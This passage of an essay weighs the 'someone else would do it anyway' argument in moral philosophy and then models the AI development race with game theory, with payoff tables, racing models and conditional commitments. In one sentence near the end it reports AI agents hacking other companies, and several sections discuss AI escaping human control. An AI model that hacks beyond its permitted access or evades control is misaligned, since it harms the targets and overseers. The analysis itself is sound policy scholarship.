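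A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams rejected both this answer and the reasoning behind it. If only results matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so the other man's enthusiasm for weapons becomes a reason for George to work on them. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. George may also have built his life around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons, and Williams says it is an attack on his integrity to expect him to set that opposition aside because of another person's plans.

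Williams compares George with Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives in a small South American town. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks the consequentialist is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. But he adds that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because refusing to do a harmful thing does not make someone else do it.

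Integrity only partly answers premise 4. Williams gives no rule for when it should decide the matter, although the nineteen lives are an obvious difference between the two cases. Also, only people with a commitment against the work have this reason to refuse it. George's keen contemporary could take the job without compromising his integrity, so if taking it would be wrong for him too, there must be some other reason.

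### Glover's bandits

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) defends consequentialism against Williams in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He begins by admitting that the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" would also cover hired killers and torturers for the South African police, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Most of us wouldn't take the excuse seriously from a torturer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only results matter.

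Sometimes people mean only that their own share of the harm is tiny. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they feel some moral doubt about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, and each bowl holds 100 beans. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover replies with a *principle of divisibility*. If 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit has therefore done a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to one lunch, as before.

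This doesn't answer someone who says that others would do the harm anyway. If a bandit stays at home and his cousin goes instead, the villagers lose just as many beans. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover draws on the American philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include every fact that affects the results. Here it becomes "what if every chemist accepted such a job whenever an equally good chemist would otherwise take it?", and the same research would go on.

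Glover thinks side effects are more likely to provide an answer. A chemist who refuses the job could do useful research elsewhere that the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle may also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, whereas a candidate who fails to get the job will probably only complain about the lack of jobs. A chemist who joins in order to work slowly has to deceive the employer every day, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes other people readier to sell. Williams had doubted that effects on George's feelings or on other people could change the consequentialist's answer. Glover thinks they often can, but concedes that they may not be enough to change it for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

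Such a scientist might still have a duty to refuse. The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover calls this attitude "excessively self-regarding" when other people suffer for it. In a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, an old woman once gave an onion to a beggar, so an angel uses it to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them and shouts that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back. Glover thinks that someone who let nineteen people die to preserve their own integrity would make the same mistake. He says we may admire a person's character without thinking their decision right.

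The story is a good criticism of refusing when refusal makes things worse for others. It doesn't apply when the builder's part makes no difference, because then refusing harms nobody else.

### Acts that do harm together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts that being replaceable matters when people do good. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Five people are available, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five stay, each can claim credit for saving twenty miners, but the ten others die needlessly, so that person should go. Parfit concludes that an act should be judged morally by how much better or worse off it leaves people than they would otherwise have been.

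Parfit then applies this rule to a case in which two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot changes whether he dies, so by the rule neither one harms him, but it would be absurd to say that neither X nor Y acts wrongly. Parfit therefore adds that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together do harm.

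The difficulty is deciding whom to include in the group. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit solves this by taking the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here is X and Y.

This works less well when the replacement is only waiting. Suppose X shoots a man, and Y would have shot him if X hadn't. Y has done nothing, so X's shot is the only harmful act, and the man would have died without it. To group X and Y together, we have to treat Y's readiness to shoot as an act. The same is true of George's case, because his rival does no weapons research if George takes the job. Another problem is that a large labour market can have more than one smallest group. If 30 chemists would each accept any of ten jobs, 21 must refuse before a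 job stays empty, and they could be any 21.

If X shoots someone whom Y was waiting to shoot, it would be very strange to say that X did nothing wrong because Y would have done it anyway. This suggests that the wrongness of shooting someone doesn't depend entirely on whether it changes the outcome.

### Whether one refusal can matter

Many philosophers have tried to show that single acts make more difference than they seem to. They are responding to what Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the inefficacy argument, which holds that since one act won't change the outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to avoid the act.

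The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies with probabilities. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the farm raises and kills one more. In general, suppose *n* people act, their acts do a total good of *g*, and one unknown act among them triggers a harm of size *B*. The expected value of each act is then

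*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

The average effect of each act is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total good. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) disputes using this average to estimate the expected effect of a single act. If shops and suppliers routinely throw away surplus stock, for example, one purchase may be much less likely to trigger an order than the average suggests.

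A harder case for Kagan is a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch increases the current too little for the victim to feel, but all of them together cause agony. Kagan argues that some switch must still act as a trigger, since the victim's experience changes between the first and the last. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this doesn't follow, because a large change may consist of steps that don't matter individually, just as no single grain turns sand into a heap.

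Applied to a job offer, Kagan's method shows how certain the replacement has to be for the lesser-evil argument to hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that George would do 100 units of harm in the job and his rival would do 120. If there is a chance *p* that the job stays empty when George refuses, the expected harm from refusing is 120(1 − *p*), which is less than 100 whenever *p* is greater than one in six. A rather small doubt about the replacement can therefore reverse the argument. If the replacement is certain, however, refusing has no expected benefit.

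Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) suggests that people can help to bring about a result even if no one of them makes the difference, as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act. A chemist's refusal to work can help to close a laboratory if enough other chemists might refuse too, but it doesn't help if willing replacements are certain to fill every job.

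### Complicity and the duty not to do harm

If results don't explain why it is wrong to do harm that others would do anyway, perhaps taking part is wrong in itself. In *Complicity* (2000), the American philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, however little difference they make. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, but Kutz holds that each crew shares accountability because it meant to do its part. This avoids Parfit's difficulty about the waiting replacement, because George would be taking part in the laboratory's project and a rival who never got the job would not.

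Being accountable for a harm doesn't settle whether one should have stayed out, though. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for humanitarian organisations, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly a person contributes, and how important the contribution is. Being easily replaced can make the contribution less important without reducing it to nothing. They discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid agencies fed desperate people but also strengthened the killers who controlled the camps. They argue that an agency could be complicit and still be right to stay.

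An older argument is also relevant, that our duty not to do harm is stricter than our duty to prevent it. A thief who takes a bicycle that another thief would have taken an hour later still has to give it back, because he owes the owner a duty not to steal, whatever the other thief plans. Glover doubts that the difference between acting and failing to act can matter this much, and even Williams thought it too unclear to settle the hardest cases. The argument is most convincing when the act directly wrongs somebody. George's research would hurt people only if others later made and used the weapons, so complicity probably explains the objection to his job better than this argument does.

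McMahan's *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* examines Frances Kamm's claims, in *Intricate Ethics*, that responsibility for an act's bad effects can sometimes pass entirely to the person on whose behalf one acts, and that this can affect whether the act is permissible. These claims could help Jim, who would be carrying out the mildest form of the captain's threat. They help George much less, because he can turn down the laboratory job without anyone being shot.

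### Replaceability in choosing a career

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people should consider how replaceable they are when they choose a job. Suppose Sophie, a charity doctor, would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves only one extra life a week. She might do far more good by earning $150,000 a year elsewhere and giving two-thirds of it to the best charities, because the person who would otherwise have had that job probably wouldn't have donated the money.

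MacAskill applies the same reasoning to morally controversial jobs. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, the company will probably emit no more carbon dioxide than it would with another engineer, and the people who receive her donations will be better off. If a job harms particular people, MacAskill requires the harm to be an unintended side effect and the good to sufficiently outweigh it, unless the worker would do less harm than her replacement. He rules out working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard altogether, even though somebody would readily replace a camp guard, so even he does not treat being replaceable as a sufficient excuse.

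He challenges critics to explain why we admire Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. But Schindler chose the lesser evil, and his taking part made an enormous difference. His example doesn't excuse someone who does a harmful job as well as a replacement would and keeps the salary.

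MacAskill admits that people in such jobs may burn out, fail or gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests that they pledge publicly to donate. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog reports a harsher objection from Allen, who claims to have worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. Allen was asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." The traders as a group could not reply that the harm would have happened anyway, though any one of them could.

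Comparing yourself with your replacement can also give the wrong answer. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that replacements form a chain. If George takes the job, his keen rival will look for another, possibly at another weapons laboratory, and displace somebody else there. George may then have slowed the research in one place and sped it up in another. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had promoted the argument, partly retreated from it in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It advises that anyone using replaceability to show that a job has little effect needs a much more detailed analysis to be confident, and that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable.

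### No difference, lesser evil and self-defence

Premise 4 is false as a general rule unless we are willing to excuse the torturer and the camp guard. A strict consequentialist has to excuse them if every side effect cancels out, which is a strong reason to doubt strict consequentialism. Kutz holds that a willing participant remains fully accountable under the "no difference" version. The excuse is more plausible for work only distantly connected to the harm, such as Sophie's engineering. There it may reduce a person's complicity enough for an ordinary reason, like supporting a family, to outweigh what is left.

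The "lesser evil" version is stronger, and for a consequentialist it creates a duty. George would have to take the job if the total result was better, even if he could earn the same elsewhere. Williams would let him refuse. Lepora and Goodin's approach would allow him to join if he could reduce the harm enough, but he would still be complicit in the rest. Jim, unlike George, knows that nineteen people will live, and the people at risk are asking him to act. Someone who claims to be the lesser evil should therefore be able to say how certain the improvement is and whether those who bear the danger would agree to it.

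Replaceability has little to do with self-defence. When a country arms against a rival, both end up armed, so neither takes the other's place. Glover notes that a state that disarms because universal disarmament would be best might be destroyed if no other state disarms. Most people who reject consequentialism also accept a right of self-defence, but only if the threat is real, nothing less harmful would be enough to meet it, and the danger to people who threaten nobody is proportionate. The fact that a rival would build the technology anyway doesn't by itself satisfy any of these conditions.

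Two countries could both meet these conditions and still leave each other worse off than if neither had armed. Parfit pointed out that people who trust each other can escape such a situation through conditional commitments, but he thought this was harder for nations.

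## Working out which game the rivals are playing

Two rivals who trusted each other might both hold back, or one might use the other's restraint to get ahead. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did, without working out which would happen. Whether it is one depends on how much each side values winning, how much it fears losing, and how likely it thinks a disaster is.

### One table, three games

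Suppose two sides must each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other has chosen. The numbers here are invented. If both hold back, each gets 80. If only one races, there is a risk *q* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the racer gets 100 and the other side gets 40. If both race, the pressure makes each cut more corners, so the risk rises to *p*, and each gets 70 if they avoid disaster. The table gives our side's average result, and the other side faces the same figures.

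| What happens | Our average result | *q* = 10%, *p* = 40% | *q* = 25%, *p* = 40% | *q* = 25%, *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| We race alone | 100(1 − *q*) | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| They race alone | 40(1 − *q*) | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Both race | 70(1 − *p*) | 42 | 42 | 28 |

When *q* is 10 per cent and *p* is 40 per cent, racing is better for us whatever they do. If they hold back, we get 90 by racing instead of 80, and if they race, we get 42 instead of 36. They reason the same way, so both sides race and get 42 each, although each would have got 80 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested partners who can each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because even if we were certain they would hold back, we would still gain 10 by racing.

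If *q* rises to 25 per cent, racing alone is worth only 75, so we do best to hold back if they do. If they race, we still do better to race, because that gets us 42 instead of 30. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. A stag hunt has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer the equilibrium in which they hold back, but a side that holds back while the other races does badly.

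If *x* is the chance that the rivals hold back, holding back gets us 80*x* + 30(1 − *x*) on average, and racing gets us 75*x* + 42(1 − *x*). Holding back is better when 5*x* is more than 12(1 − *x*), so we need to be more than 12/17, or about 71 per cent, sure that they will hold back too.

When *p* is also 60 per cent, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither side needs a promise from the other. The advantage is only 2 points if the rival races.

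One more combination produces the game called chicken. If *q* is 10 per cent and *p* is 60 per cent, each side wants to race only if the other doesn't. Each side can gain by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, so a public statement that "we can't pause" may be a bargaining move.

### Why beliefs about risk can matter more than goodwill

Neither side cares about the other in any of these cases. The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt only because both sides think racing is more dangerous. With these payoffs, the game changes when *q* passes 20 per cent.

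An August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a general rule. If winning would add *W* to what a side has now, and disaster would take away *D*, racing against a rival who holds back is a mistake once the risk is above

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

In the table, *W* is 20 and *D* is 80, which gives 20 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the figure is 10 per cent. So anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma implies that the risk is below some such figure, and should be willing to name it.

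Goodwill could also solve the prisoner's dilemma in the table, since each side would hold back if it valued a point for the other at 0.23 or more of a point for itself. But few governments care nearly a quarter as much about a rival country as about their own. A hostile government that puts *q* at 25 per cent is easier to make an agreement with than a friendly one that puts it at 5 per cent. Estimates of risk can also change much faster than goodwill, and in both countries at once, after an accident or a convincing experiment.

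The two sides must also know each other's estimates. If we think *q* is 25 per cent but they think it is 10, they will race whatever we do, so we will do better to race too. Even if both sides privately put it at 25 per cent, they may race because each thinks the other is less worried.

### How much safety racers give up

The table takes the risks as given, but in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to work out how much risk competing teams would choose to take. They assumed that somebody will build a powerful AI, so the only open question is how carefully it will be built.

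In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. A larger *μ* makes winning depend more on capability and less on lowering safety.

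Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that victory is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

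*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams therefore raises the danger. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe, but it gains as much as before by overtaking the others.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the lead of the best team over the second best matters. The best team must stay just far enough ahead that the second has no reason to gamble. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the best team takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster when enmity is 1, but only a 40 per cent risk when enmity is 0.5.

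When *μ* is 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information can be harmful because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, since it has little chance otherwise, and two teams that know they are close in capability will both cut corners to win. Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because the winner will probably be a strong team that didn't need to gamble. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it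 can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

### Luck, hostility and falling behind

In that model the highest score always wins, which makes a tiny lead extremely valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state's chance of beating its rival is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

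where the lead is the difference between their scores and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if *m* is 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

Luck also changes the finding about information. When luck matters enough, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. States with very different capabilities compete less, and those with similar capabilities have less to gain by cutting corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

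They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. As the estimates narrowed and success looked more certain, the United States became secretive and spent far more. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have had much the same effect.

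The side that is behind may be more dangerous than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But between bitter enemies, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. Amodei's plan to lengthen the American lead could therefore make Chinese developers less careful if their government thinks losing would be intolerable.

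*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. Its scoring illustrates another possible game, which game theorists call a deadlock. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. If the risk of ruin is below about 13 per cent, both players do better when both are unsafe, so an agreement to hold back would make them worse off.

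### Whether a decisive weapon is a reason to race

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence often assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments understand the stakes and care most about survival. They conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the country winning it.

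First, a rival that expected America to dominate it permanently might attack American data centres before the project was finished. Second, if the system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten its owner as well. Third, the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that the other will, compared with 71 per cent in the table above. This is why they think that even quite unreliable ways of checking could be enough.

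The 11 per cent depends on how little they think a lone racer would gain. A government that valued racing alone at 11 instead of 2 would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether such a government is making a mistake depends on how likely attack, loss of control and a coup really are, which can't be worked out from the model.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which a government would choose to build. Suppose American officials think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. In the example, the 20 per cent is fixed, but if American restraint could bring it below 10 per cent, the same officials should hold back.

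Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a catastrophe must seem before the game changes. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and causes none, but is less likely to win. For two equally capable states in a race where the winner takes everything and luck matters little, their formulas give this result:

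- Both race if they think a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If luck matters more, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

When one state is well ahead, another outcome is possible. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, and both think a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader will then pause even if the laggard races, since it will probably still win. The laggard will race because that is its only real chance of winning.

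In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. The model therefore compares careful with careless development, and its results apply only loosely to an agreement never to build superintelligence.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

In most of these models, each side chooses once, but real companies can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. *Pacing* here means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

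The result depends on how the danger compares with two possible gains. Suppose a firm's profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if it raced instead of pacing, whatever speed its rival chose. If both raced, each would grow only 4 points faster, because they would take customers from each other. In the simplest version, where the danger is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

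- If the danger is below 4 per cent a year, the firms race, and both earn more than they would by pacing.
- If it is between 4 and 10 per cent, they may end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above 10 per cent, it no longer makes sense for both to keep racing, and they can sustain pacing.

In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race makes pacing possible, because a firm that speeds up gains only briefly before its rival speeds up too and both are worse off. But firms in this range can also get stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing, so neither firm wants to slow down first.

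This is the most useful of the recent models for judging an agreement between companies, because it lets them respond to each other and slow down partly. But it assumes that firms care only about their own profits. A firm in the example would accept a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, because the harm to other people doesn't reduce its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that harm.

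Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, a firm that stops can't start again. If monitoring is slow enough in that model, one possible outcome is that both firms race until disaster is certain.

### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that AI differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. In an ordinary arms race, getting ahead makes a country safer. If AI could escape everyone's control, rushing might be the losing move. Grace compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, thinking that someone else might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

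Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers the objection that the companies are obviously racing by arguing that people can race even when it isn't in their interest. Chess champions who play chess at a tournament that gives prizes only for checkers don't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, several cities might hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

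This is a good objection to treating the speed of AI companies as proof that speed is in their interest. Whether speed is against their interest still depends on *q*, *p* and the payoffs, which can differ between a company's leaders and everyone else. Grace points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors. A founder who would gain fame and billions by winning could be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the public is in a stag hunt.

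Some formal models support the opposing view, partly because of their assumptions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so racing always looks better than pausing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do include risk. They find that countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when that advantage is smaller. But they assume that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, which rules out a successful agreement not to build it.

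The more serious argument for the opposing view is about secrecy and a winner-takes-all prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence can't be a model for AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can retaliate if another country fires first. If a rival secretly builds a working superintelligence, there may be no chance to retaliate. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting.

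Suppose the loser in the table gets nothing instead of 40. When *q* is 25 per cent and *p* is 40 per cent, the game is still a stag hunt, but holding back is now best only if we are at least 89 per cent sure that they will hold back too. Secrecy makes it harder to be that sure. So Ash and Aschenbrenner could be right that both sides will race, even if both would rather hold back.

A bigger prize for the winner can make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. If racing alone and avoiding disaster were worth 120 instead of 100, racing alone would be worth 90 on average when *q* is 25 per cent, which is more than the 80 from holding back. The fear of losing makes trust harder, but a side that trusts its rival is tempted to cheat only if the prize for winning is large enough.

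*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which the rivals don't slow down even after smaller disasters. This seems too pessimistic as a general prediction. A disaster can change people's estimates of *q* even if the prize stays the same, and the table shows how much that can matter. OpenAI's pause in training after its agents hacked other companies was small, but it happened without any change in the prize.

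### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but several companies and more than two governments could affect the outcome. If one racer can spoil an agreement, we need to be 71 per cent sure that all the others will hold back. With five rivals deciding independently, we need to be about 93 per cent sure of each one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each would be better off on average if nobody reached AGI. Mergers could therefore make the race safer, though they would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

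Each government also contains several players with different aims. A president who faces an election in two years may care more about a visible lead over China than about a risk ten years away, while a defence ministry may want a weapon that the finance ministry considers a waste. Roussel and colleagues admit that these domestic contests can produce decisions that are bad for the country as a whole. A foreign government therefore has to predict who will win the domestic argument, as well as work out what would serve the other country's interest.

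Cooperation can be easier when rivals choose repeatedly, as Fudenberg and Koh show, because each side can respond to the other's last move. But repeated play can also end dangerously, because the threat of a future race no longer restrains a side that thinks it is a month away from a decisive lead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American–Chinese contest as a series of games and finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Two countries could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma this year and a stag hunt three years later.

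Many of the models also offer only two choices, racing or stopping, while companies and governments are mostly discussing partial slowdowns, which have different payoffs. A three-month delay for testing might remove much of the risk while giving up little of the prize. But it is harder to tell whether a rival is working at half speed than whether it has stopped.

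## Designing a conditional commitment

A conditional commitment can remove a side's fear of being the only one to hold back, but if it is badly drafted, everyone can keep racing without breaking it.

### What the promise changes

In the prisoner's dilemma from the payoff table, each side gets 80 if both hold back and 42 if both race. A side that races alone gets 90 and leaves the other with 36. If we promise to hold back whatever the other side does, they still get more by racing, so they race and we get 36. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a promise can solve a prisoner's dilemma only if it is conditional.

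Now suppose each side can sign a binding promise to hold back that takes effect only if the other side signs too.

| Who signs | Our result | Their result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Only we do | 42 | 42 |
| Only they do | 42 | 42 |
| Neither | 42 | 42 |

If they refuse, our promise never takes effect, so we race and get 42 instead of 36. If they sign, we get 80 by signing and 42 by refusing. Signing therefore never leaves us worse off, and the same is true for them. Neither side can get the 90 anymore, because a side that refuses to sign no longer faces a rival who is holding back.

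Making the promise conditional is just as useful in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, we had to be about 71 per cent sure that the rival would hold back before we did the same. With a conditional promise, any chance that the rival will sign is enough reason for us to sign.

All this assumes that the promise binds. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) says that parties need an enforceable promise whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. He notes that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend them money without it. Rival governments have no court that can enforce their promises to each other, so they need some other way to remove the incentive to cheat.

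### Why two promises need a trigger

Suppose each side says only, "I will hold back if you do." Both keep their word if both hold back, but also if both race, since neither condition has been met. Each can wait for the other indefinitely. The promises rule out one side racing while the other holds back, but they don't settle whether both will hold back or both will race.

One solution is a common start date. Both sides agree to hold back starting on 1 March if both have signed by the end of February. Each side's commitment then depends on the other's signature, which it can check before it has to do anything. With more parties, a neutral body can collect the pledges and announce when there are enough.

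Another solution is a rule that calculates everyone's obligations from their pledges. Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, proposes that each party submit a schedule showing how much it will do for each level of effort by the others. The rule finds every combination of efforts that fits all the schedules and puts the largest into effect. If the schedules fit both an outcome where both parties race and one where both hold back, the rule therefore selects the one where both hold back.

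An example comes from Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. Country A passes a law promising to cut 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year for every 2 billion that the world cuts, up to a limit of 10 billion. Countries B, C and D each pass a law promising to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 billion meet everyone's conditions, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. If D passes no law, the other three can reach only 26 billion. B and C then owe nothing, and A has nothing to match. (The figures are purely illustrative, since 34 billion tonnes is about three times what the world emits in a year.)

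American states are trying something similar with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member state has passed a law giving its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but the laws take effect only when the members have at least 270 electors, enough to decide the election.

Heitzig's rule makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Heitzig proves that it can lead to any outcome that leaves every party at least as well off as having no agreement, including no agreement itself. If everyone else offers nothing, one party can't improve matters by offering more, but a group that can talk beforehand may be able to move together to a better outcome. Heitzig and colleagues tested the rule with computer agents that learned by trial and error. In a simple game, the agents did significantly better with the rule than without it, though not as well as they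 could have. Results in a larger model of climate and trade were inconclusive, and the simulations assumed that everyone complied.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described an exact version of the mutual promise in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) explains that both players can use a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise punishes the other player, which in the payoff table means racing. If both submit this program, both hold back. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program races. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*.

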